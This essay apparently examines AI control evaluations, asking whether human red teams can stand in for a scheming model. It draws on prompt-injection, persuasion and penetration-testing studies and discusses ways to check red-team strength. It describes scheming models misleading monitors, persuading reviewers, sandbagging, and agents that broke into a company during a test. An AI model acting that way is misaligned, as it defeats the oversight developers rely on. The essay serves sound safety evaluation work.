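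### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that two rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are of the same kind and the measured rates are valid estimates of them. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Nobody could conclude from it which treatment was better, however many patients took part.

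Attack studies make a similar mistake when they give one side more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one method achieved 89 per cent of its goals and another 31 per cent. The first method had 392 responses per goal to choose from, while the second had one. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, repeating each request 50 times without any attack method achieved 83 per cent of the goals.

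Scoring errors can also create a difference where there is none. Suppose an attack really succeeds with probability α. If the judge recognises a share t of the successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, the measured rate will on average be

tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose people and an AI system both have a true success rate of 10 per cent, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of the successes on each side. If it wrongly counts 2 per cent of the people's failures as successes but 12 per cent of the AI system's, the measured rates are 10.8 and 19.8 per cent, so the AI system seems almost twice as good. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that automatic judges may well make more errors on some kinds of attack than on others, and recommend reporting the error rates separately.

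A fair comparison between people and AI systems needs the same target, goals, budget and scoring. Budget is the hardest to match. Twenty attempts may take a person a whole evening and an AI system a few minutes, so the winner can depend on whether the budget is measured in hours, money or attempts.

A contest on equal terms shows who is the better attacker, but the competitiveness assumption is about a red team that normally has more time and practice than the AI system would have in deployment. If people match an AI system on equal terms, a red team with these advantages should do at least as well as that system would in deployment. If the AI system wins, the assumption could still be true, because the red team's advantages might make up the difference, but the contest doesn't measure how much they help.

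### Attacks on AI agents

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an AI agent can read as it works, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. This is related to control because safeguards often include AI models, which a scheming model might try to mislead.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that human experts routinely outperformed the automated attacks then available. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. By putting in more effort and adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Both human and automated attacks succeeded, so the study does not show that people plan better, but it does show that a near-zero success rate can result from a weak attacker.

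Nine months later, OpenAI reported that an automated attacker called GPT-Red had outperformed people. OpenAI's researchers had trained it by having it attack other models while those models learned to resist. The training used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI had spent on reinforcement learning for its recent production models, according to the paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers took scenarios it had not trained on from a public contest held in late 2025. They replaced the human attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and people in 13 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement published with the paper.

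The target and goals were the same, but the budgets were very different. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes the original contest, which was open to anyone. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, an average of about $86 per participant. Their experience varied, they could choose which models and scenarios to work on, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. A professional red team with months to spend on one target would presumably do better than the average entrant.

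It is also unclear whether the two figures count the same thing. In the announcement, OpenAI describes them as shares of scenarios, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe their comparison in terms of average attack success rates. The contest's totals show how much this can matter:

| Way of counting the human results, all 13 models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Successes as a share of about 272,000 attempts | 3.2% |
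| Successes as a share of about 68,000 attacks submitted for judging | 12.8% |
| Pairings of a model and a scenario in which anyone succeeded | at least 56% |

The last figure is a minimum, calculated from the collection of attacks that Dziemian and colleagues assembled afterwards. The collection contains 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for any pairing of a model and a scenario, so at least 298 of the 533 possible pairings must have had a successful attack.

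R(red) requires the success rate of the best attack the people found, and none of these figures is quite that. The average across submissions includes the work of beginners. Counting any success at all is too generous, because one success in several hundred attempts may be luck. A fairer test would run the best human attack in each scenario many times and compare its success rate with GPT-Red's. GPT-Red might well still do better, but probably by less than 84 to 13.

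GPT-Red is also a poor stand-in for a scheming model, because it had an enormous amount of practice at attacking. The paper's results for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that the researchers only prompted to attack, are more informative. It did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test attacks on the target first. A scheming model would usually have to attack without testing first. On this evidence, an ordinary model was about as good as a group of people of mixed ability, although OpenAI has released more capable models since.

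Wallace and colleagues also had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. The two made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. So an attacker that seems competitive against weak safeguards may fall behind against strong ones, which are usually what a developer is trying to certify.

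The comparison with people measured planning and execution together, because each attack needed both an idea and wording that worked on the target. The result is encouraging for control evaluations as far as execution is concerned, because a red team can also train a model, and GPT-Red shows how much such training can achieve, at least when the model doesn't resist the training.

The evidence on planning is mixed. OpenAI says that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers independently found the same class at about the same time. They also caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it did not consider. The comparison could not show much about planning skill because the contest's organisers had already chosen the harmful goal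 and where the attacker could intervene, whereas a scheming model would have to choose both itself.

OpenAI later reran the human attacks from the contest on a newer model, GPT-5.6. None of them worked, and one apparent success was a scoring error. GPT-Red made new attacks on the same model and had a success rate below 4 per cent. A developer that used only the old human attacks would have measured a rate of zero and might have reported a pass that GPT-Red's results would have overturned. This comparison was unequal too, because the people had written their attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker with different methods might do better than GPT-Red.

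### Persuasion with a strategy from people

A scheming model might try to talk a human reviewer into approving something harmful, so a red team may need to be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. In most of these, the persuader tried to convince a member of the public of a position on a British policy question. The researchers measured agreement from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation, and compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something neutral.

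The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than random members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 5.6 points further than the top performers from a persuasion tournament. They also moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

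The comparison was well matched because the researchers assigned the audience at random and both sides argued for the same positions under the same scoring. The main difference was speed. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

The AI systems' advantage was in carrying out their strategy, which the debaters could not do as well even after learning it. The researchers had instructed the AI systems to use the strategy that earlier research had found most effective. Forty-three of the debaters later returned for coaching, in which they could read those instructions, talk to the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Measured within each experiment, the AI systems' lead fell from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after it, but the debaters' own improvement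 was small enough to be chance. The lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI systems write at human length and speed.

A final experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the neutral chat. An AI system increased them by 21.3 pence, again using a strategy the researchers had chosen.

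These results favour having the model carry out the attack in a control evaluation. If the test includes a conversation with a reviewer, messages written by a red-team member may fail where the model's own would succeed. Having the attack policy write them makes its skill count towards R(red). The size of the model's advantage depends on the deployment, however. The model may be no better than a skilled person at persuading a reviewer who exchanges only short, slow messages with it.

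Most of the effect on opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading would matter little in a control setting, where a reviewer may only have to approve something once.

The study does not show whether an AI system would have chosen such a good strategy by itself. An auditing exercise that Anthropic cites in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview has a similar limitation. People supplied much of the test model's strategy, and nobody knows whether the model could have devised one as good. The exercise is therefore evidence about how well the model could carry out a strategy, but it doesn't help compare human and AI planning.

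### Finding weaknesses in a real network

A test measures planning better when nobody tells the attackers where to look. In a penetration test, security professionals try to break into an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers scored each weakness by how serious it was and how much technical skill it took to find and exploit.

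One version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent system, came second overall and beat nine of the ten people. The budgets were fairly close. The people had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only the system's first ten hours. The system cost $59 an hour to run, against about $60 for a professional. The ranking does not depend much on the scoring formula. The system would also have come second if findings were scored only on seriousness, and third if they were scored only on technical difficulty or if only the number of valid findings counted.

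Most of the other agents did worse than most of the people. Three found nothing, two of them because they refused the task. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten people when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two when it ran inside another agent system, and none when it ran inside a third. A low score for an AI system may therefore mean that someone equipped it poorly, which is the elicitation problem again. If the researchers had tested only the existing systems, they would have concluded that professionals were clearly ahead.

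People had found some weaknesses that ARTEMIS missed. The researchers gave the system hints of varying strength about four of these, and it found each one at least once. They concluded that it struggled mainly to recognise opportunities rather than to exploit them. In control evaluation terms, people were better at this part of planning and the AI system was good enough at execution, which supports having people choose the plan and the model carry it out. But the evidence is weak because the test covered only four weaknesses, with one try at each level of hint.

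The ten professionals also differed a good deal in what they found. Together they found 49 weaknesses, but nobody found more than 13. Most participants found the same two, and most of the others were each found by only one or two people. A red team of one or two professionals would therefore have missed much of what the ten found, so a developer should be cautious about a pass that depends on the ideas of a very small team.

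All ten people also missed a weakness in an older server, where their usual tools did not work, although six of them found the same weakness in another server. Both versions of ARTEMIS found it in the older server. This is a small example of the blind spots that worry critics of human planning, because the people knew about the weakness but their way of working kept them from finding it.

Unlike in a control evaluation, the attackers did not have to avoid being caught, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would otherwise have stopped. A system can be good at finding weaknesses and still be bad at exploiting them unnoticed. Lin and colleagues also point out that ten hours is short for work that usually takes one or two weeks, and that ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

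The study tested AI models from 2025. Judging by what OpenAI reports about Astra, the ability that limited ARTEMIS has improved since then. Even if professionals were still better at spotting opportunities in 2025, developers should not assume that they are better at it than current models.

Some case evidence suggests that people fail to foresee what AI agents will do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and METR's August report on the incident describes behaviour that the test's designers had not planned for. One reason the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives for automating part of its work, in *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, is that a safeguard that stops its human testers might still fail against an agent that outperforms them.

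None of these contests included a team of people working with an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages. The red team in a control evaluation does combine people with an AI system, so the results for people alone probably underestimate it. An AI system that beats unaided people might not beat people who have the same system working for them. For planning, though, this advantage depends on whether the system gives the red team its best ideas.

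## How the strength of a red team can be checked

Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team is more capable than the AI system it stands in for, and they are unsure whether any red team could be more capable than a sufficiently advanced system. Redwood's researchers distinguish making a red team competitive from showing that it is, and they are reasonably hopeful that they could at least notice when one is not. Most of the available checks can expose a weak team, but a good result is only mild evidence of a strong one.

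### Planted weaknesses

Laboratories check a test by running it on a sample known to be positive. Kaur recommends doing the same for red teaming, using a reference model known to have the ability in question, and complains that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed on them. In a control evaluation, the evaluators could do the equivalent by planting a serious weakness in a set of safeguards without telling the red team. If the red team often misses the weakness, its failure to beat the real safeguards is little evidence that they work.

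Kaur's formula shows how strongly a failed campaign suggests that safeguards are sound. If the red team beats flawed safeguards 90 per cent of the time and sound ones 10 per cent of the time, a failed campaign is nine times as likely against sound safeguards as against flawed ones. A developer who began at even odds can then be 90 per cent confident that the safeguards are sound. If the red team beats sound safeguards 85 per cent of the time rather than 10, perhaps because the evaluators allow attacks that no real model could make, the ratio falls to 1.5. Even five independent failed campaigns are then weaker evidence than one was in the first case. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that a red team is a good test.

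Measuring these rates takes many trials, because a red team that finds nine out of ten planted weaknesses might have a true rate as low as 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The check also covers only weaknesses that people can think of, since people choose what to plant. It can reveal that a team is careless or not trying, but it provides little evidence about methods unlike human ones.

### Separate teams and varied strategies

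Redwood's researchers recommend having several red teams work independently before pooling their ideas. Pooling makes the attack stronger, but the independent phase is more useful as a check because the overlap between the teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how much they all missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by counting how many animals from one catch reappear in the next.

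Suppose one team finds ten workable attacks, another finds eight, and four of these attacks are the same. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40 per cent. If its eight attacks are also 40 per cent of all workable attacks, the total is 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about six remain unfound.

The estimate assumes that every attack is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Both assumptions usually fail in ways that make the estimate too low. Teams with similar training tend to find the same obvious attacks, so their findings overlap more than those of independent teams would, and an attack that no person would think of has no effect on the estimate. Little overlap is a clearer sign that the teams missed attacks. In the university network test, most of the weaknesses discovered were found by only one or two of the ten professionals, which suggests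 that there were many more to find.

A developer can also check how varied the attempts were. AISI says current control evaluations are limited because they rely on researchers to identify and test the most effective attack policies, and suggests that training attack policies with reinforcement learning may help. In one of its case studies, AISI warns that the choice of attack policy can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading.

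*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how many distinct, confirmed weaknesses an automated red team found per unit of time, how many of six threat categories it covered, and how far its attacks differed from known ones. Some of these measures could be adapted to check the strength of a red team in a control evaluation. However, a red team can cover all six categories and still miss a dangerous attack that falls outside them. And when safeguards pass, there are few successes to count, so evaluators also need a log of failed attempts that records each idea, the hours spent on it and why the team gave up. Twenty variants of one idea should count as one idea, and an idea that the team dropped for lack of time should not count as one that the safeguards defeated.

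### Success plotted against effort

Redwood's researchers also suggest plotting the red team's success against the time it has spent, then extending the curve to judge whether the team would have won with more time. If there is too little data to draw a curve, they think the team should probably keep working.

Extending the curve is harder than it sounds. In an invented example, a red team works for eight weeks against fixed safeguards, and the limit is 1 per cent. The evaluators measure the success rate of its best attack so far at four points. With w as the number of weeks, two formulas fit the measurements about equally well:

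Levelling off: 0.9w / (w + 4)

Slow growth: 0.15 × (1 + log₂ w)

| Weeks of work | Measured | Levelling off | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.18% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| 8 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 16 | – | 0.72% | 0.75% |
| 52 | – | 0.84% | 1.01% |
| 104 | – | 0.87% | 1.16% |

Under the first formula, the success rate never reaches 0.9 per cent, so the safeguards would pass however long the team continued. Under the second, each doubling of the time adds 0.15 percentage points, and the rate crosses the limit after about 51 weeks. Both formulas are reasonable, the first for a problem with a limited stock of good ideas and the second for one where ideas become harder to find but never run out.

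Another eight weeks of work would hardly help to choose between them, because their predictions for week 16 differ by only 0.03 points. Even 10,000 test runs would leave a margin of error of about 0.17 points either way.

How far the evaluators need to extend the curve depends on how well they think the model plans. If they think it plans about as well as this team does after eight weeks, the disagreement about later weeks doesn't matter. If they think its planning might be worth two years of the team's work, one formula gives a pass and the other a failure. But to convert the model's planning into weeks of human work, the evaluators already need a view on how the model compares with the team, which is what they wanted to find out.

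Neither formula allows for a sudden new idea. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a tournament in which red teams attacked AI programming assistants. One red team redesigned its system between rounds, and its success rate against one opponent rose from 22 per cent to over 90 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the opponents were anonymous and the researchers matched them across rounds by the wording of their refusals. Still, a curve drawn from the earlier system's results would have predicted the next round poorly. A flattened curve may mean only that the team has run out of ideas. AI systems may also be able to improve beyond the level at which people plateau, since the automated attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained far outperformed human red-teamers.

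If the red team never succeeds, the curve is flat at zero and there is nothing to extend, but evaluators can still score partial progress. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports both the success rate and how far each attack advanced along a reference sequence of steps. If a five-step attack stalled at step one in week one and at step four in week eight, the team was getting closer even though its success rate stayed at zero. However, the score depends on the reference sequence, so it could miss progress by another route.

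Plotting a red team's results over eight weeks can be misleading, because the team's effort may vary from week to week. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used the average number of attempts per successful attack to compare how well OpenAI's o1-preview resisted human testers when it had more or less computing power to think with. To keep the testers' effort even, the researchers hid the compute setting from them, randomised the order and rotated the testers. A control evaluation can't copy the blinding exactly, because the red team normally has a full description of the safeguards, but it can rotate people and record hours and attempts.

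*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses red-team results to estimate how much effort a novice would need to get past a developer's safeguards. The red team has at least as much access as a novice, sees its score after every submission and may pick the easiest requests, so the estimate should be too low rather than too high. The assumption that expert red-teamers outperform novices is much more plausible than the one in control evaluations that they outperform a scheming model.

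### Predicting good strategies

Independent teams, varied attempts and a flat curve all provide evidence about human red-teamers. The proposed prediction test compares people with the model directly by measuring whether a model can predict the strategies that training discovers in another field. In one variant, the model estimates how well different strategies would do in a field where it has had no training. In both versions, the model must answer without reasoning in readable text, because a scheming model would also have to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning.

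The test also helps show whether a model could hold back successfully during reward-based training. To do so, the model would have to know better than the people writing the demonstrations which actions to avoid. A model that predicts no better than they do would struggle.

If the model scores well above the human experts, evaluators have good reason to doubt the red team's plans. An ordinary score is only weak reassurance, because the model may be underperforming on purpose. Redwood's researchers assume that models cannot resist being trained on questions with known answers, so evaluators can use this training to make an ordinary score more reassuring. The training needs many such questions, and attack planning has few, so evaluators have to assume that a model's skill at prediction in other areas is a fair guide to its skill at planning attacks.

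### Safeguards that fit one red team

Each time the blue team repairs its safeguards using what the red team found, the same red team's next result becomes harder to interpret. Safeguards can overfit to known attacks, just as a statistical model overfits when it matches the data it was built on but does badly on new data. Repairs that stop only the attacks already found can therefore produce a false pass, in which the safeguards withstand the same red team but would fail against new attacks.

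Published defences against outside attackers show how large the effect can be. Nasr and colleagues, who fully or substantially broke all 12 defences they tested, partly blame researchers who reuse general-purpose attacks from earlier work without adapting them to the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests several defences against an adversary that knows what it faces. Each had already been evaluated against the attacks of its day, and the paper presents its results as the outcome of a harder test, not as a correction of the earlier results.

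The usual remedy for overfitting is to hold some data back, so the red team gives the blue team only some of its attacks and keeps the rest for a final test. Suppose a red team has 20 attacks that each succeed about 5 per cent of the time, and it shows the blue team 14 of them. After the repairs, those 14 succeed 0.1 per cent of the time. If the other six still succeed 3 per cent of the time, the repairs were too narrow. If they also drop to 0.1 per cent, the repairs work against at least some attacks the blue team had not seen.

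How much this proves depends on how the evaluators chose the six. If they are slight variants of the 14, stopping them proves little. Kaur recommends testing against whole families of attack absent from the original set, and reporting the gap between known and new ones. Because six is a small sample, as many as 39 per cent of this team's other attacks might still get through even if the safeguards stop all six completely, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure assumes the six are a random sample of what the team could produce, and it does not apply to attacks from anyone else.

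Held-back attacks are also weaker tests because the red team designed them for the old safeguards, while a scheming model would face the new ones and could plan for them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with ones that adapt after seeing how the defence responds. Some defences that did very well against the fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of the adaptive ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had picked for being vulnerable. But a defence that stops old attacks can still be weak against new ones.

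A better final test would give a fresh red team time to adapt its attacks to the repaired safeguards. Once the blue team has learned from those attacks, the next final test needs another fresh team, and skilled attackers who know the developer's systems may be scarce.

### What the red team stands to gain

All these checks assume that the red team is trying. A team that wants the deployment to go ahead can stop early, leave its best idea untested or pursue dull variants of an old one. Its effort curve will flatten and its held-back attacks will fail, as they would against excellent safeguards.

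This can happen even if everyone on the team is honest. Suppose a red-team member owns $2 million of shares in the developer, and a delay would lower the shares' value by 1 per cent. If they find a serious flaw that causes a delay, they lose $20,000, so a $5,000 bonus for the discovery still leaves them $15,000 worse off. Balesni and colleagues say that the incentive to find flaws has to outweigh the incentive to avoid delay, and regard how to arrange this as an open problem.

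One proposal is to pay red teams for the flaws they find, and more for serious ones, so that they look for the worst flaws first. Redwood's researchers go further and suggest that red-team members own no equity and earn most of their income from bounties for success, so that they make more money when the evaluation shows danger. They would also make whistleblowing easy and keep the evaluation simple enough that a whistleblower could readily produce embarrassing evidence that it was badly built. Balesni and colleagues add that the organisation's culture should encourage people to report flaws even when doing so has serious downsides.

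Bounties can bias an evaluation toward false failures, because a team that is paid for every success will press for unrealistic attacks and generous scoring. False failures are safer than false passes, but a developer that sees too many of them may stop taking the results seriously.

The blue team's incentives also matter because they affect overfitting. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying its members more if the red team gives up after fewer rounds. This rewards repairs that stop more than the last attack, but it also gives the blue team a reason to dispute every proposed attack as unfair. Balesni and colleagues also suggest bonuses that depend on incidents over several years of real use, and choosing some members for their concern about the threat. Company shares, which are a problem for the red team, might improve the blue team's incentives by giving its members a stake in the company's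 long-term future.

### The case for and against outsiders

Outside testers have less to lose from a delay. Balesni and colleagues suggest including people from government institutes or specialist organisations, and Kaur argues that better methods cannot remove the conflict of interest when developers test themselves. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which gives guidance on misuse safeguards, also recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

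The objection to external red teams is that outsiders don't know enough about the developer to attack well. They may not know how staff really use the model, which checks people skip when they are busy, or where old software is still running. Redwood's researchers expect external red teaming to fail without much of this context. A weak external team could give a false pass, just as an unmotivated internal one could. The researchers think an auditing organisation attached to the developer, with deep knowledge of its systems, might work. The developer would have to trust it with sensitive information, and an auditor that depends on one client for its income may come to share that client's interests.

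Soto says "the more, the better" about outsourcing the red team, because it saves the developer's researchers time. Much of that saving disappears if outsiders need months of briefing before they can attack competently.

Outsiders can contribute without carrying out the attacks. Kaur thinks their distinctive role would be to judge whether an evaluation's design can support the claim the developer bases on it, including whether the evaluation had enough trials and covered enough kinds of attack. Insiders could attack while outsiders plant the weaknesses, choose which attacks to hold back and read the log of failed ideas. This split makes a lack of effort easier to notice, though it doesn't make the insiders try harder.

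### What the judge has to check

The judge settles disputes about fairness, so the judge can lower R(red) as much as a lazy red team can. For example, a red team might propose 20 attacks and the judge might rule three of them unrealistic, including one that would have succeeded 8 per cent of the time. If the judge is wrong about that attack, the evaluation can end in a false pass even though the red team found the attack and argued for it.

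Balesni and colleagues propose ways to align the incentives of the two teams but not those of the judge, which also need aligning. A judge has a reason to rule attacks unfair if their career depends on the launch, and to accept any attack if their income depends on finding danger. Soto, who proposed the neutral green team, also suggests documenting the whole process for external review. The most important documents for that review are the rejected proposals and the reasons for rejecting them. If a dispute is about an attack's realism rather than its safety or cost, the judge can have the attack run anyway and report the result separately, so that a reviewer can see how much the ruling affects the evaluation's outcome.

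The judge must also decide when testing is over. Deployment can go ahead when the red team runs out of acceptable proposals, so a tired or unimaginative team allows it sooner than a good one. Before agreeing that the proposals have run out, the judge should find out why they stopped. If the team's success rate was still climbing in its last week, or the team had missed most of the planted weaknesses, the judge can ask for more time or a different team.

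## What a pass is worth when the assumption is doubtful or false

A developer can have good reasons to think its red team was competitive, and the available checks can strengthen those reasons, but the developer will never be certain. It has to combine a measured success rate with some doubt about whether that rate is any evidence of how a scheming model would perform.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the general problem. When a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible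 flaw.

### Why doubt sets the bound

Let c be the probability that the red team was competitive, and r the risk from a scheming model if it was. If the red team was not competitive, the test puts no limit on the risk, so the developer has to allow for harm being certain:

risk given scheming ≤ c × r + (1 − c) × 1

With c at 90 per cent and r at 1 per cent, the limit is 10.9 per cent. By the rule of three, ten times as many clean runs would lower r to 0.1 per cent but the limit only to 10.1 per cent, and no number of further runs could bring it below 10 per cent.

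| Confidence that the red team was competitive (c) | Limit with r = 1% (about 300 clean runs) | Limit with r = 0.1% (about 3,000 clean runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 70% | 30.7% | 30.1% |

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same difficulty. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who believes that a system's failure probability is below y, but thinks there is a probability x that this belief is wrong. If nothing else is known, the lowest failure probability the expert can safely claim is x + y − xy, which is the formula above with x = 1 − c and y = r. This is never smaller than x, so to claim a failure probability of one in 1,000 based on a belief that it is below one in 10,000, the expert must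 be 99.91 per cent confident in that belief.

If a control evaluation has an r of 0.1 per cent and a limit of 1 per cent, c must be about 99.1 per cent. By comparison, the defender of control in the LessWrong exchange put the chance of trouble from unfamiliar abilities alone at 10 to 20 per cent.

More runs don't help much because they mainly reduce the doubt that the result was luck. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a system handles 4,602 test demands without failing, which supports 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. The remaining 1 per cent is doubt about luck, and more testing reduces it. But the calculation also assumes that the tests represent real use and that the testers notice every failure. Further tests of the same kind don't show whether those assumptions are true, and the same goes for the assumption that the red team is competitive.

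When a flawed argument concludes that the risk is close to zero, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that for middling estimates, a flawed argument could overstate the risk as easily as understate it.

The 10.9 per cent is still an upper limit, and it applies only if the model is scheming. Redwood's researchers imagine a developer that thinks there is an 80 per cent chance its model is not badly misaligned. Multiplying by the remaining 20 per cent would lower the limit to about 2.2 per cent, but the developer would then be relying on an estimate of the model's motives, which a control evaluation was supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers' ambitions for the method are fairly modest. They think well-run control evaluations could probably show that the risk of an AI takeover, given scheming, has been reduced to roughly 10 per cent.

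### Replacing the worst case

The largest term in the formula comes from assuming that harm is certain if the red team was too weak. A developer with separate evidence that the risk would be at most b even then can use b instead of 1:

risk given scheming ≤ c × r + (1 − c) × b

If b is 20 per cent, the limit falls from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent. Ten times as many clean runs would lower it further, to 2.1 per cent, so more testing becomes worthwhile again.

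Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls this kind of evidence a backup claim. Suppose 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but the other 10 per cent have one on one flight in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the bad models. If the manufacturer were certain of the one-in-ten-million figure, evidence for a weaker claim, such as one in ten thousand, would be superfluous. Regulators like to see it anyway, and Strigini thinks they are right to, because it limits how high the risk could be if the main claim is wrong.

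A backup claim has to hold when the red team was weak. A second result from the same red team would be useless, since whatever spoiled the first probably spoiled the second. Restricting the deployment would support the claim better. For example, the developer might use the model only for work in which even an unopposed attack would rarely cause the unacceptable outcome. The argument for b would then not depend on whether people can plan as well as the model.

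A developer can also look for a second argument for the main claim. Ord and colleagues point out that an independent argument reduces the doubt but cannot remove it. If two arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being unsound and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 1 per cent. If the second is unsound in half the cases where the first is, that chance rises to 5 per cent. Arguments that rely on two human red teams with similar training are probably closer to the second case.

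A third option is to claim less. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares a developer that makes a very strong claim of safety with one that makes a weaker claim it can be more confident in. The safety margin m weakens the claim in this way. In an invented example, the red team succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the developer is 90 per cent confident that the model would do no better. It is 97 per cent confident that the model would succeed at most three times as often, and 98.5 per cent confident of at most ten times as often. The three claims give limits of 10.9, 5.9 and 11.4 per cent. The middle claim gives the lowest limit because the extra confidence lowers it by more than the looser rate raises it, but a very wide margin cancels this gain.

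In ordinary engineering, the strongest remedy for doubt is experience with the system. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 90 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Before the system has handled any demands, the expert must allow for a failure probability of about 10 per cent. After only 50 demands without a failure, this falls to 0.13 per cent, because a system as unreliable as the worst case assumes would almost certainly have failed by then.

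A scheming model's failures aren't random, because it can behave well for months while it waits for a good opportunity. A quiet period is therefore better evidence about accidents than about scheming, and it gives little indication of what would happen when the model acted. The reasoning of Bishop and colleagues also requires that past use be representative of future use and that someone notice every failure, and a scheming model would try to undermine both conditions.

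### Starting from a prior belief

The worst-case formula ignores anything the developer believed about its safeguards before the test. A Bayesian calculation starts from that belief and adjusts it.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a scheming model could beat the safeguards. If the model could not, the red team never succeeds. If it could, the red team finds a working attack 80 per cent of the time. The red team then fails in all of the 70 per cent of cases where the safeguards are good and in a fifth of the 30 per cent where they are not. After a pass, the chance that the model could beat the safeguards is

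(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 8 per cent

If the red team would find a working attack only 30 per cent of the time when one exists, a pass lowers the chance that one exists from 30 per cent to about 23 per cent. The two developers should therefore draw very different conclusions from identical test results.

Repeating the test helps if the campaigns are independent. The figure falls to 1.7 per cent after two failed campaigns by the stronger team, and to 0.3 per cent after three. But if one in ten working attacks is a kind no human team would think of, the figure cannot fall below about 4 per cent, however many human teams try.

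A pass should also make the developer less confident in its red team, because a useless team would pass even bad safeguards. Suppose the developer is 90 per cent confident that its team would find any attack the model could, and thinks that otherwise the team would find nothing. With the same 30 per cent prior that the safeguards are bad, 73 per cent of evaluations end in a pass, 63 per cent with a good team and 10 per cent with a useless one. After a pass, the developer's confidence in the team should therefore fall from 90 to about 86 per cent.

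The c in the worst-case formula has to be the developer's confidence in the red team after the pass, which is lower than it was before. It falls further when the safeguards looked poor to begin with. If the developer had thought a model had a 60 per cent chance of beating them, a pass should lower the developer's confidence in the red team to 78 per cent, so a surprisingly good result is a reason to check the red team again.

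With the 30 per cent prior, the chance that the safeguards are beatable after this pass is about 4 per cent, well below the worst-case limit. The figure is lower only because, for the cases in which the red team was useless, the developer now uses its original guess of a 30 per cent chance that the safeguards are beatable instead of assuming that they certainly are. The lower figure is no improvement for a developer with no good basis for that guess.

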